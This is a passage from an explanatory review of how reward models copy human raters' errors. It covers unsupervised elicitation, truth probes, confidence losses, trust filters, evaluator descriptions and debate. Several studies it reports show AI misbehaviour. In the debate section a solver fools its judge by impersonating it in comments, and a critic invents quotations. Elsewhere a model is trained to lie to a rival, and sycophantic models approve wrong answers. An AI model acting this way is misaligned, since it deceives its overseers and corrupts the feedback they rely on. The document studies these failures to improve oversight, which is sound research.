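| Labels, in that order | Probability of each label, given the other two | P | I | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, true, true | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | −0.32 | 0 | −15.8 |
| True, false, false | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | −1.07 | 0 | −53.5 |
| True, false, true | 0.2, 0.3, 0.2 | −4.42 | 0 | −221 |
| True, true, true | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | −0.15 | 2 | −9.7 |

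The correct labels score well because the model can infer from any two of them that "true" means correct arithmetic, and so predict the third. The exactly reversed labels also follow a rule, and their only disadvantage is that this rule contradicts the ordinary meaning of "true". The labels in the third row follow no obvious rule, so the model predicts them badly.

Marking everything true gets the best score, despite the contradiction, because a run of identical labels is easy to continue. Wen and colleagues found that the penalty alone left many contradictions, so ICM also repairs them directly.

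The search starts by randomly labeling a few examples, usually eight. Suppose 5 + 5 = 8 and 3 + 4 = 7 are both labeled true. ICM picks another claim, 5 + 5 = 10, and gives it the model's most probable label, say true. That contradicts the label on 5 + 5 = 8, so ICM tries every consistent pair of labels for the two claims and keeps the pair with the best score, which labels 5 + 5 = 8 false and 5 + 5 = 10 true.

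If the new set scores higher than the old one, ICM accepts it. If the score falls by d, ICM still accepts it with probability $e^{-d/T}$. The temperature T drops during the search, so ICM can escape a bad start but becomes more selective later. It can also return to examples it has already labelled.

For preference labels, the consistency rule is that A can't be better than B while B is better than A. When the researchers dropped this rule on a preference dataset, the search almost always gave every example the same label.

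### Results against correct and human labels

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on Llama 3.1 base models with 8 or 70 billion parameters. The table gives the models' accuracy on new examples after training or prompting with each kind of label:

| Task | Correct labels | Human labels | GPT-4o's labels | ICM's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school mathematics problem correct? (GSM8K) | 78.1% | – | 75.1% | 77.0% |
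| Is this answer true, or a common misconception? (TruthfulQA) | 92.0% | – | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Which answer is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | – | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 80.5% | Well below ICM | 77.0% | 79.7% |

On Alpaca, ICM did better than the labels of real raters. But one rater labeled each training comparison, while the test used the majority verdict of four. Part of ICM's advantage may therefore come from random error in the human labels, which a majority vote partly removes. If all four raters tend to make the same mistake, the test counts that mistake as correct, so it can't show whether ICM avoided it.

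The blog posts give clearer evidence, because the author's gender doesn't depend on what raters think. Five experienced readers got about 60% of a sample of test pairs right. When the researchers put the readers' labels for 48 other pairs in the prompt, the model did much worse than the 80% it reached with its own labels.

This is the strongest evidence that human labels can limit a model's judgment, because the labels came from people, the right answers were known, and each comparison kept the base model the same. Most of the experiments in earlier sections either used a small model in place of the raters or lacked an independent right answer.

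This result still isn't evidence of copying. Only 53.8% of the readers' training labels were correct, so they carried little information about the task, and random labels might have done as much harm. Wen and colleagues don't report whether the model repeated the readers' particular mistakes. They also tested this by prompting a model, not by training a reward model.

Another experiment compared ICM's labels with correct labels that had random errors added until both sets were equally accurate. The model did better with ICM's labels on every task. In the experiments on weak supervisors, however, random errors were the least harmful kind. The two results probably differ because the model would make ICM's mistakes anyway, so learning from them does little harm.

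### A Claude assistant trained without human labels

Anthropic, where many of the researchers worked, also used ICM to train reward models for Claude. The results changed between versions of the paper, *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. The first version, from June 2025, describes an assistant built on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The unsupervised reward model used to train it scored 75.0% on RewardBench, compared with 72.2% for one trained on Anthropic's own human labels, and the assistant won 60% of direct comparisons.

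The final version, from January 2026, replaces this with an experiment on a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers had the base model label which answer in each of 5,000 pairs was more helpful, harmless and honest. They trained one reward model on those labels and another on human labels, then used each reward model to train an assistant.

The two assistants did equally well on average. The unsupervised one scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and coding. It also learned faster, about 2.5 times as fast on chat. Wen and colleagues suspect that Anthropic's human labels are better on mathematics and code, where an answer is more clearly right or wrong. The scores came from the reward model for Claude Opus 4, which presumably also learned partly from human preferences, so a mistake common among raters could have raised either assistant's score.

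The results for reward models are less favourable. Training on 5,000 labels from ICM worked slightly better than training on 5,000 human labels for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but worse on average for Claude Sonnet 4. Most of the reward models scored close to chance on two hard parts of RewardBench, but the Sonnet model trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%.

A stronger model has more knowledge of its own to draw out, which could favor the opposite result, but it can also learn more from good labels. *WorldPM* found that the 72-billion-parameter model's advantage grew with the number of preferences. ICM's 5,000 labels did produce a better reward model than a small set of 512 human labels, by 6 points with Sonnet and 15.2 points with Haiku.

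### Simpler methods do nearly as well

*Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026) examined which parts of ICM matter and found that much simpler methods performed nearly as well. On Alpaca, a model prompted with a single, randomly labelled example scored within a point of its result with several correctly labelled ones. The example presumably showed the model what kind of answer to give, and the rest came from what the model had already learned.

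On the mathematics task, the model scored about 61% with random labels and about 68% with correct ones. The researchers closed much of that gap by having the model label some examples, then label them again with its first labels in the prompt.

These results make ICM's success less surprising and suggest that matching the performance from a few thousand correct labels isn't a demanding test on such tasks. When the researchers used more than ten times as many correct labels, accuracy rose by about 10 points on both mathematics and Alpaca. The simple unsupervised methods mostly didn't improve with the extra examples, and some fell to near chance. The researchers didn't test ICM at that scale.

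They also had trouble reproducing ICM with its published code. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. Someone with correct labels could have stopped the search at its peak, but ICM is meant for cases where nobody has them. On the blog posts, the base model scored about 75% with no examples, 10 points higher than Wen and colleagues had reported, so there was less for ICM to elicit.

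The TruthfulQA result may also be inflated, because the consistency rule used information about which answers to a question share the same correct label. If the model is sure that one answer in such a group is false, the rule labels all the others false too, including those the model couldn't have judged.

### Why coherent labels are often correct

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) explains such methods in terms of compression. A hundred true-or-false labels with no pattern take 100 bits to write down. If a model assigns a probability of 0.9 to each label after seeing the earlier ones, an efficient code needs only about 15 bits. Looking for coherent labels therefore means looking for labels with a short description, given what the model learned in pretraining. ICM uses a close variant, in which the model predicts each label from all the others.

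Qiu and colleagues analyze a version of this approach that also uses some correct labels. They prove that its worst-case guarantee is strongest when the pretrained model's expectations are as close as possible to the process that produced the right answers. They warn that this result concerns a lower bound on accuracy and doesn't show that coherence works better in practice than other ways to discourage complicated answers.

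In one of their experiments, a small model with 0.6 billion parameters judged mathematics solutions by GPT-5, some honest and some written to be convincing but wrong. The model gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities. But the honest ones scored higher on coherence, which the researchers measured by how much the solutions to related problems helped to predict one another.

The theory also indicates where the approach could fail. Suppose the model can predict labels that follow popular opinion with a probability of 0.95. Encoding a hundred of those labels takes only about 7 bits, so a search for the shortest description would choose them over the true ones. The method can't distinguish a true rule from a false one that is just as systematic and more familiar. The best-fitting labels could still be the ones a human simulator would give, even though no rater supplied any.

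### When another feature is more salient than truth

Wen and colleagues designed one task that ICM was bound to fail. They supposed that a user prefers any poem that mentions the sun, but asked the model only which of two poems was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because nobody had told the model about this preference and it had no reason to connect the sun with quality.

The problem is harder when the model does have the right concept but another one is more prominent. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built datasets to test this in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They tried unsupervised methods and easy-to-hard methods, which train on easy questions with known answers and apply the result to harder ones. Some methods used prompts and others linear probes.

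In the mathematics test, Llama 3.1 8B had to pick the correct one of two solutions. The researchers added a line to each prompt in which the user is unsure but reports which solution a professor thinks is correct. The professor's choice was random, so it carried no information. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Unusual punctuation in one solution changed most results by less than 5 points, and a different verb tense by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion did more harm because it is more salient to the model.

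Two other datasets had labels for two different features, so the researchers could see which one each method had found:

| Dataset | What the prompt asked for | What most methods found |
|---|---|---|
| Political statements (LIAR) | Whether the statement leans left | Political leaning |
| Political statements (LIAR) | Whether the statement is factually correct | Political leaning |
| News comments (Civil Comments) | Whether the comment is toxic | Toxicity |
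| News comments (Civil Comments) | Whether the comment is sexually explicit | Toxicity, at least as much as explicitness |

When the prompt asked for facts, only the kind of method that combined many probes matched factual correctness better than political leaning. An unsupervised reward model could likewise score answers by their politics, even if no one asked for that.

Canavan and colleagues list human beliefs among the features that might be more salient than truth. Discarding the raters' labels keeps the model from learning the errors in them, but it doesn't remove the model's knowledge of what people think or the preferences it had after pretraining, such as Llama's for "Freedom" and Gemma's for "Love". It also discards the information in the labels about which of the model's many concepts the developers want.

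### Uneven examples and unanswerable questions

Unsupervised methods often assume that about half the examples are true, but real data may be much less balanced. For instance, almost all the commands an AI agent runs will be safe. Canavan and colleagues tried to detect malicious sequences of commands after training on data that was 99% or 100% safe. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen malicious sequence as more suspicious than a randomly chosen safe one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

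No method that used the uneven data scored above 0.75. A probe trained only on easy statements about which of two numbers is larger reached 0.87 on Llama 3.1 70B, but only 0.67 on the 8B model. So even very easy statements can sometimes help find a useful notion of truth in a stronger model.

In mathematics, two kinds of unsupervised probe did much worse when all the training solutions were correct, but about as well as usual, or better, when all were wrong. Canavan and colleagues found this surprising, and it suggests that nobody yet fully understands what such probes learn.

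The last test mixed mathematics solutions with political claims that have no right answer, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give confident scores to the solutions and middling scores to the political claims. Some methods ranked the solutions well, with an AUROC above 0.8, but all of them gave almost equally confident scores to the political claims. A reward model built this way might score contested opinions as confidently as arithmetic errors.

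The researchers had hoped to solve these problems by combining many probes, or by training one probe on both easy labels and unlabelled hard examples. Both approaches helped in some cases, but neither was reliable. The researchers did not test fine-tuning or ICM itself. In place of ICM, they used a method that needs less compute and that Shrivastava and colleagues had found about as accurate.

Failures like these would also be hard to notice, because developers would use an unsupervised method where they have no trustworthy labels to check its results against.

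### Do models trained to answer wrongly still represent the truth?

Even if a reward model has copied its raters' mistakes, its network might still contain the information needed to correct its scores.

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, tested this by training models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make a systematic mistake when the name was "Bob". On addition problems, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he accepts 31 + 46 = 87 and rejects 31 + 46 = 77. They trained each of eight base models on each of twelve tasks, which made 96 "quirky" models.

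Each layer of a language model represents a piece of text as a long list of numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to score whether the text is true. Mallen and colleagues chose the weights using Alice's prompts, where they knew the model was answering correctly, and then applied the same weights to Bob's prompts. A probe that tracked the model's output would repeat Bob's mistakes, while one that tracked the model's knowledge would still give the right answers.

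Probes on the middle layers mostly gave the right answers. The best probe recovered 89% of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance. Probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's output instead, so the researchers used the earliest layer where a probe came close to its best performance on Alice's prompts. Choosing the layer this way requires no correct labels for Bob's prompts.

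They also trained probes only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. A developer who can check simple answers but not difficult ones is in a similar position. The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.79. A probe that had learned Bob's answers scored 0.53, and one trained on correct labels for Alice scored 0.87, so the best probe recovered about 75% of the gap between those two scores. This share tended to be higher for more capable base models.

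Unsupervised probes did worse. One common type recovered 54% of the gap when it learned from Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when it learned from all the questions, including Bob's. Mallen and colleagues concluded that being able to use unlabelled hard questions, the main attraction of these methods, gave no benefit here.

They also tried to detect when a model was answering as Bob, without trying to correct its answers. They trained a detector on only Alice's easy questions to flag unusual patterns in the probes' outputs across layers. It separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of about 0.94. Developers could use something similar to choose which of a reward model's scores to check by hand.

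These models are an easier case than a reward model trained on flawed labels, because their training still required correct answers to Alice's questions and so rewarded keeping the knowledge. Training doesn't reward a reward model for keeping its knowledge of a bug that its raters always miss. The researchers also trained most of the quirky models by changing only a small set of added weights. When they changed the whole network, as developers often do for reward models, the best probe's share fell from 76% to 69% on the models they compared.

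### What a truth probe measures

On Alice's prompts, "the correct answer" and "the answer this model should give" are always the same, so a probe trained only on those prompts could have learned either one. This is the same ambiguity as the one between the translator and the simulator.

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, built a game in which the prompt states a secret value, 0 or 1, and the model should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B by reinforcement learning until it gave the rival a false answer every time. A probe trained on conversations with the ally scored an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with the rival, which means it was wrong almost every time.

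A second probe, which learned from correctly labelled conversations of both kinds, scored 1.000 on the same internal states, so the truth could still be read from them despite the first probe's low score. The first probe had picked up something closer to the answer the game called for. In another comparison, two probes that were both perfect on conversations with the ally scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same set of conversations with the rival. Testing a probe only where the model is honest therefore can't show how well the probe will work elsewhere.

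The fix requires labelled examples that the model gets wrong. For a reward model, these are answers that someone knows the raters misjudged, and labels for those are the hardest to get.

The prompt states the secret value, so the probe might just be reading a stored copy of it. In another version, an untrained Gemma model had to work out the value by comparing two quantities. A probe did no better than guessing in the early layers but was perfect in later ones, which looks more like the model computed the value. However, finding a fact with a probe doesn't show that the model uses it. When Jayabahu pushed the trained Gemma model's internal state in the direction the successful probe had found, at most 2 of 1,000 false answers became truthful.

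A probe might also measure how plausible a statement sounds. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) raises this concern about its own truth probes, which were trained on plain true and false statements. It compared them with a probe that separated falsehoods people of a certain era believed from other falsehoods. The two kinds of probe pointed in nearly unrelated directions. This suggests that a network can represent what people believe separately from what is true, which is encouraging for reward models, though the evidence comes from models playing historical roles.

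### Turning internal features into rewards

If probes can find knowledge that a model's output doesn't reflect, developers could train on the probes' scores directly. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) describes doing this at Goodfire, a company that studies how neural networks work internally. The researchers wanted Gemma-3-12B, an open Google model, to make fewer false claims in long factual answers.

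One set of probes finds the factual claims in an answer and flags those that are probably false. The model then keeps, retracts or corrects each flagged claim. Another set of probes reads the internal state of a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the revision, and estimates whether the revision has dealt with the mistake. That estimate is the main part of the reward in reinforcement learning.

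The complete system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model when it chose the best of 32 attempts at each revision. Most of that reduction came from the revisions. They directly removed errors worth 13 points, and inserting them while the model was still writing made the rest of the answer more accurate, which accounted for another 35 points. Without the monitoring system, the trained model made only 10% fewer false claims than the original.

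The researchers also compared the probes with Gemma's stated judgment. They generated 256 revisions of each false claim and selected one either with the probes or by asking Gemma to grade each one from 1 to 10. The probes' choices succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often. So Gemma's internal states contained information about the quality of a revision that its grades didn't reflect.

A small probe on a frozen network may also be less able to copy mistakes than a reward model whose weights are all trained, because the probe can only use simple combinations of features the base model already has. This is similar to the theory of students that can't express their supervisor's errors. Prasad and colleagues make a similar point about why probes need less data, but they didn't test whether their probes resisted systematic errors in the labels.

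The method does depend on labels. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, labeled which claims were false and which revisions succeeded, and the probes learned to predict those labels. Gemini also graded the final results. The team checked many of its judgments by hand, but any mistake Gemini made consistently could have been built into the reward and then counted as an improvement.

Training against a probe could also teach a model to fool it. The frozen copy makes this harder, because the model can't raise its reward just by changing its own internal states. It has to write text that the original network represents as a good revision. After 360 training steps, there was little sign that the model had learned to fool the probes, which selected successful revisions about equally often whether they read the trained model or the frozen one. Prasad and colleagues say longer training might change this.

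## Can training on flawed labels be changed so that fewer errors are copied?

Developers who discard the raters' labels also lose the information in them about what people want. They could instead keep the labels and try to train the model to copy fewer of the errors. Stopping training early or keeping the model close to its pretrained state can help, but neither method distinguishes right labels from wrong ones. Copying predictable errors improves the model's fit to the labels, so a method that favours correct judgment needs evidence beyond those labels.

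### Giving weight to the student's own verdict

Burns and colleagues took that evidence from the student itself. Their confidence loss rewards the student for being sure of its own answers, even when they contradict the weak labels:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}(f, f_w) + \alpha\,\text{CE}(f, \hat{f}_t)$$

CE is cross-entropy, the usual loss for matching a probability. The student's probability is $f$ and the weak supervisor's is $f_w$. The last term, $\hat{f}_t$, is the student's own verdict, rounded up to 1 if $f$ is above a threshold $t$ and down to 0 otherwise. The formula is equivalent to ordinary training on a blended label:

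$$\text{target} = (1-\alpha)f_w + \alpha \hat{f}_t$$

The weight α starts at 0 and rises steadily over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the rest. The threshold moves so that exactly half of each batch counts as "yes". Without a rule like this, a student could presumably lower its loss by becoming certain of the same answer for every example.

Suppose the weak supervisor likes tidy comments and gives the plain, correct file-opening program only a 30% chance of being the better answer. The student gives it 80%. If the threshold is 0.5 and the student's verdict doesn't change, a large student's target develops like this:

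| Progress through training | α | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0.30 |
| 7% | 0.25 | 0.475 |
| 13% | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| 20% onwards | 0.75 | 0.825 |

At first, training on the label moves the student towards preferring the buggy program. By the end of the warm-up, training makes the student slightly more confident that the correct program is better.

The arithmetic is the same when the student is wrong. If the student gives the buggy program an 80% chance of being correct and the supervisor gives it 30%, the target is again 0.825, and training makes the student more confident in its mistake. Once α is above 0.5, the target is always closer to the student's current verdict than to the opposite one, whatever the supervisor's label. The labels can then change that verdict only indirectly, through what the student learns from other examples.

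On language tasks, the loss worked very well when the student was much stronger than its supervisor. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, median PGR rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. The students repeated fewer of their supervisors' mistakes, and in a few settings they matched the correct answers more often than their supervisors' answers. Smaller students did slightly worse with this loss than with plain training, perhaps because their own predictions weren't much better than the labels.

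The loss did little when errors were very easy to copy. In the test that put the supervisor's verdict in every prompt, the loss raised average PGR only from 0.2% to 4.6%, and results varied widely between tasks. The student may have learned to repeat the verdict while α was still small. If so, the loss would then have reinforced the copied answers as if they were the student's own. A reward model that quickly learns to favour tidy comments could have the same problem.

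There is also little evidence that the method helps reward models. On the ChatGPT preferences, Burns and colleagues got their best results from extra training on text, not from the confidence loss. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) tried the loss on harmlessness preferences with GPT-2 models and found only a slight gain. The researchers had set α to 0.2 because the loss was unstable with small batches.

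Burns and colleagues tried many other changes to training, mostly without success. They had the student rephrase each input and penalised it for answering the two versions differently. This made no difference on the language tasks they tried, although the theory about neighbouring examples suggests that it should help. A loss designed to tolerate wrong labels didn't help either. The experiments were preliminary and not carefully tuned, so they don't rule these ideas out.

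Another approach was to train a chain of models, each labelling data for a slightly larger one. This improved results on chess puzzles, especially for large students, but gave only small gains on language tasks and none on reward modelling.

### Predicting which labels are right

A developer could also try to remove the wrong labels before training. The simplest filter keeps only the labels the supervisor is most confident about. Burns and colleagues found that this helped when about 60% of the labels were correct, but not when 70% to 80% were. The filter would also keep any mistake that raters are sure about.

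*Trust Functions* describes a filter that uses the weak supervisor's internal state. After the supervisor finishes an answer, a small network takes the state of the supervisor's last layer and estimates the probability that the answer is correct. The student then trains only on the answers with the highest estimates.

The researchers trained the small network on examples where they knew whether the supervisor was right, taken from a different dataset in the same format. For multiple-choice questions, they used the answer key of MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, and then used the network to filter the supervisor's answers on five other benchmarks. For mathematics, they trained the network on one collection of problems and applied it to a harder one. For chess, both sets of puzzles came from the same website.

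The table gives some of the students' accuracies. Within each row, every kind of training used the same number of examples:

| Task, supervisor and student | Before training | Unfiltered weak labels | Filtered weak labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, OLMo2 1B to 13B | 73.8% | 74.7% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| Competition mathematics, Qwen3 1.7B to 4B | 10.9% | 19.6% | 22.0% | 22.9% |
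| Chess, OLMo2 1B to 13B | 0% | 38.3% | 41.5% | 54.5% |
| Chess, Qwen3 0.6B to 14B | 0% | 38.1% | 44.1% | 39.9% |

In the last row, filtered weak labels did better than correct ones, mainly because the filter chose more useful puzzles. When the researchers kept the same puzzles but replaced the labels that disagreed with the answer key, accuracy fell only to 43.6%, well above the 39.9% from randomly chosen puzzles with correct labels.

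A chain of models helped here too. Each newly trained Qwen model supervised the next, with a filter at every step, and the final 14B model solved 48.2% of the puzzles.

The method fails if what the network learned about which answers to trust doesn't carry over to the new data. A network trained on chess scored an AUROC of only 0.56 on multiple-choice questions, barely better than guessing. Transfer between multiple-choice datasets gave scores from 0.69 to 1.00. The near-perfect scores were all on ARC and OpenBookQA, and they may be inflated. MMLU's training set of about 100,000 questions draws on other benchmarks, including those two, so the network may have been trained on some of the test questions and their answers. The scores of 0.69 to 0.85 on the other two benchmarks, SciQ and SocialIQA, are probably a better guide to how well the method transfers.

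The filter would need changes to work on human preferences, because nobody can read a human rater's internal state. A developer might instead use the internal state of a language model that has read both answers and the rater's choice. Training the filter would still require comparisons where someone knows the raters chose wrongly. *Trust Functions* leaves noisy human labels to future work.

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) has the strong model identify when it needs the weak label. The method depends on a classifier that estimates whether the strong model can already answer the question, and the paper warns that this classifier may not be fully robust in future systems.

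If several people label the data, their disagreements are another source of evidence. *REALM* (2026) presents a training method that estimates how reliable each annotator is. In its hardest test, one reliable annotator was mixed with a growing number of near-random ones. The performance of ordinary training fell towards chance, while REALM gave the reliable annotator an increasing share of the weight. But near-random annotators don't agree with each other on wrong answers, so this test doesn't show how the method handles shared errors. If most raters miss the path bug, they will agree, and the one who noticed it could look unreliable.

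### Describing the evaluator in the prompt

A developer could leave the errors in the training data and tell the model what kind of evaluator produced each judgment. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) adds a short description of the evaluator to every training prompt. After training, the prompt describes a better evaluator than any in the training prompts, in the hope that the model will act as that evaluator would want. The method trains assistants, not reward models.

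In the arithmetic experiment, a user presents an answer to a one-digit addition problem, and the model has to reply that it is correct or incorrect. The reward depends on the evaluator's suggestibility, $s$:

| Model's reply | User's answer is right | User's answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Correct" | The larger of 1 and $s$ | $s$ |
| "Incorrect" | 0 | 1 |

During training, $s$ varied between 0.5 and 1.5, and the prompt gave it as a percentage from 33% to 100%. In the final test, the prompt gave a suggestibility of 0%, which the model had never seen.

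The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct nine times in each condition. False agreement, in which the model approves a wrong answer, averaged 47.9% without the descriptions and 21.6% with them. Accuracy rose from 51.5% to 73.8%. Attaching the descriptions to the wrong examples gave no improvement, so the extra text alone doesn't explain the gain. But three of the nine runs with correct descriptions stayed sycophantic.

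The false-agreement figures are probably shares of all the problems, about half of which contained a wrong answer. Before training, the model had 47.4% false agreement and 52.6% accuracy, which add up to 100%. If the figures are shares of all the problems, the model approved nearly every wrong answer before training and still approved over 40% of them on average after training with the descriptions.

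The task was also easier than learning from raters who are always fooled. The average value of $s$ was 1, so without a description, approving a wrong answer earned as much reward on average as rejecting it. With the description, the model could learn that rejecting a wrong answer earned more whenever the suggestibility was below 67%, which was true for half of the training range. It only had to extend a pattern it had already been rewarded for. The researchers also had to know the right answers to calculate these rewards.

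The political experiment had no unbiased examples. Harris and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on answers written from progressive or conservative viewpoints, with the viewpoint described in each prompt, and then asked it for an unbiased answer. An AI grader judged 64.8% of the resulting pairs of answers even-handed, compared with 49.8% for a model trained without the descriptions. The original model scored 82.0% before any of this training, so the descriptions prevented only some of the harm from the biased data, and not using the data would have produced more even-handed answers. The original model refused more often, at 8.7% compared with 0.5%.

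The equivalent for a reward model would be to record details about the rater with each comparison, such as their expertise or whether they ran the code, and then ask the model for the scores an expert with unlimited time would give. Some reward models already choose better answers when the prompt asks for truth or moral acceptability, so the idea is plausible.

Harris and colleagues discuss two objections. The descriptions of how the evaluators behave may be wrong, and the model could learn from those errors too. The model might also treat an ideal evaluator as implausible and fall back on the kind it knows from training. Harris and colleagues think it is easier to describe flawed feedback accurately than to give perfect feedback, but they remain uncertain about the second objection.

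### Adding a critic

All of these methods accept the evaluator's judgment as it is. Helping the evaluator judge better could leave fewer errors to copy. One proposed way to do this is debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a weaker judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested debate at Google DeepMind on competition-style mathematics problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*.

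A model about as strong as Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a solution, then acted as a critic and argued that the solution was wrong. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, was the judge. It read both and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. If six votes accepted it, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25. Training improved the solver and the critic together, while the judge stayed the same.

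| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key. The gain was only about 2 points, and Kenton and colleagues consider the later part of training more important. Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge, and its accuracy fell even as its reward rose. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained comments in which it impersonated the judge or a critic. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. This stability matters when there is no answer key, because nobody could tell when accuracy had peaked and training should stop.

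Debate helps only if it is easier to persuade the judge of a real flaw than of an invented one, and this condition didn't always hold. When critiques had no word limit, they grew longer and the critic won almost every time, because length swayed the judge. A limit of 50 to 150 words fixed this, though it left less room to explain a subtle error. One version of the instructions told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but it received no reward for doing so and had almost stopped by late in training.

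The researchers also weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting it to fewer than fifty words. The critic then often bluffed and invented quotations from the solution. When the solver could reply to the critique, accuracy recovered to nearly what the stronger judge achieved with a single critique.

In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues trained the critic with the answer key. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but it improved only slowly when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the truth. A model can know the right answer and still be unable to convince a weak judge. They also had the judge compare two solutions, which is how most preference labels are collected, and the solver learned to exploit the judge even faster than when the judge saw only one.

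The judge in these experiments was a chatbot following instructions, not a reward model trained on preference labels. The study therefore tests the quality of the supervision, but not whether a reward model copies errors in that supervision. A next step would be to have people read a critique before choosing between two answers, then train a reward model on their choices.

### Many cheap labels or fewer careful ones

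A developer with a fixed budget can also buy fewer but more accurate labels. If the errors are random, then by the earlier formula a reward model needs four times as many labels at an error rate of 30% as at 10%, so the less accurate labels are the better buy only if each costs less than a quarter as much.

*High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) reweights cheap data, such as labels from an AI judge, towards a set of 3,000 human comparisons on difficult, specialised prompts. The judge agreed with the original human choices on 68% of comparisons from Chatbot Arena. If the disagreements were random and the human choices were treated as correct, one human label would be worth between seven and eight of the judge's.

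When raters make a systematic error, buying more of their labels doesn't correct it, however cheap the labels are. For the path bug, one careful reviewer who tries the program on "/safedir_private" would help more than any number of quick raters who miss the bug.

Data quality also mattered more than quantity in a large-scale study of reward models. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that adding 12 million unchecked preference pairs to a small starting set brought almost no improvement. After people and AI models together checked and selected the data, 290,000 pairs were enough for a reward model with 8 billion parameters to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion. Fewer than 20 trained annotators did the human part over about nine months, at an estimated $0.10 to $0.70 per pair.

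Even these annotators spent at most five minutes on a pair, far less time than the code reviewers who missed bugs in McAleese and colleagues' study. The Skywork result shows that training on checked data leads to better benchmark scores than training on unchecked data. It is weaker evidence that the checks removed mistakes that are hard for people to notice.

Using a model's own knowledge can reduce the number of labels needed for training. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) describes training a probe on a model's internal states with 500 labels, then using the probe to label the rest of the data. On Anthropic's public preference dataset, chat models trained this way did about as well as models trained directly on 1,000 to 2,500 of the original labels. However, the probe would also spread any consistent error in the 500 labels to the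 whole dataset.

Careful labels also have to cover the right cases. If people can label only easy examples reliably, the model has to work out the hard ones for itself. Burns and colleagues tested this by training models only on easy examples with correct labels. Large models did well on many language tasks. In chess, training on easy puzzles improved average accuracy, but on the hardest puzzles the models did no better than without fine-tuning.

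### What it would take to catch the path bug

The methods differ most in where they get evidence that a label is wrong. The file-opening program, whose bug most raters miss, makes the differences concrete:

| Method | Evidence beyond the flawed labels | What it would need to catch the path bug |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence loss | The student's own verdicts | A base model that favours the correct program before the labels change its verdict |
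| Trust function | Correct labels for similar questions, and a model's internal state | Verified comparisons of similar code, and a signal that carries over to this one |
| Evaluation-conditioned training | A description of the evaluator | Records of how carefully each rater checked the code, including some who checked it properly |
| Debate | Arguments from a strong model | A critic that mentions "/safedir_private" and a rater who checks the claim |
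| Careful labels | More time or expertise | A reviewer who thinks of testing a folder with a similar name |

The confidence loss is the easiest method to apply because it needs no new information, but it is also the least independent. If pretraining has made the model favor polished code, the model's own judgments will repeat the raters' mistake. A trust function can correct for that only if its verified examples include answers that look good but are wrong.

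Debate and careful labels depend less on what the reward model has already learned. Once a critic has named the missing folder, a rater can create it, run the program and see whether the file opens. Many disputes are harder to settle. If the critic objects that a research plan is unlikely to work, the rater can't run a quick test and has to decide which side is more convincing.
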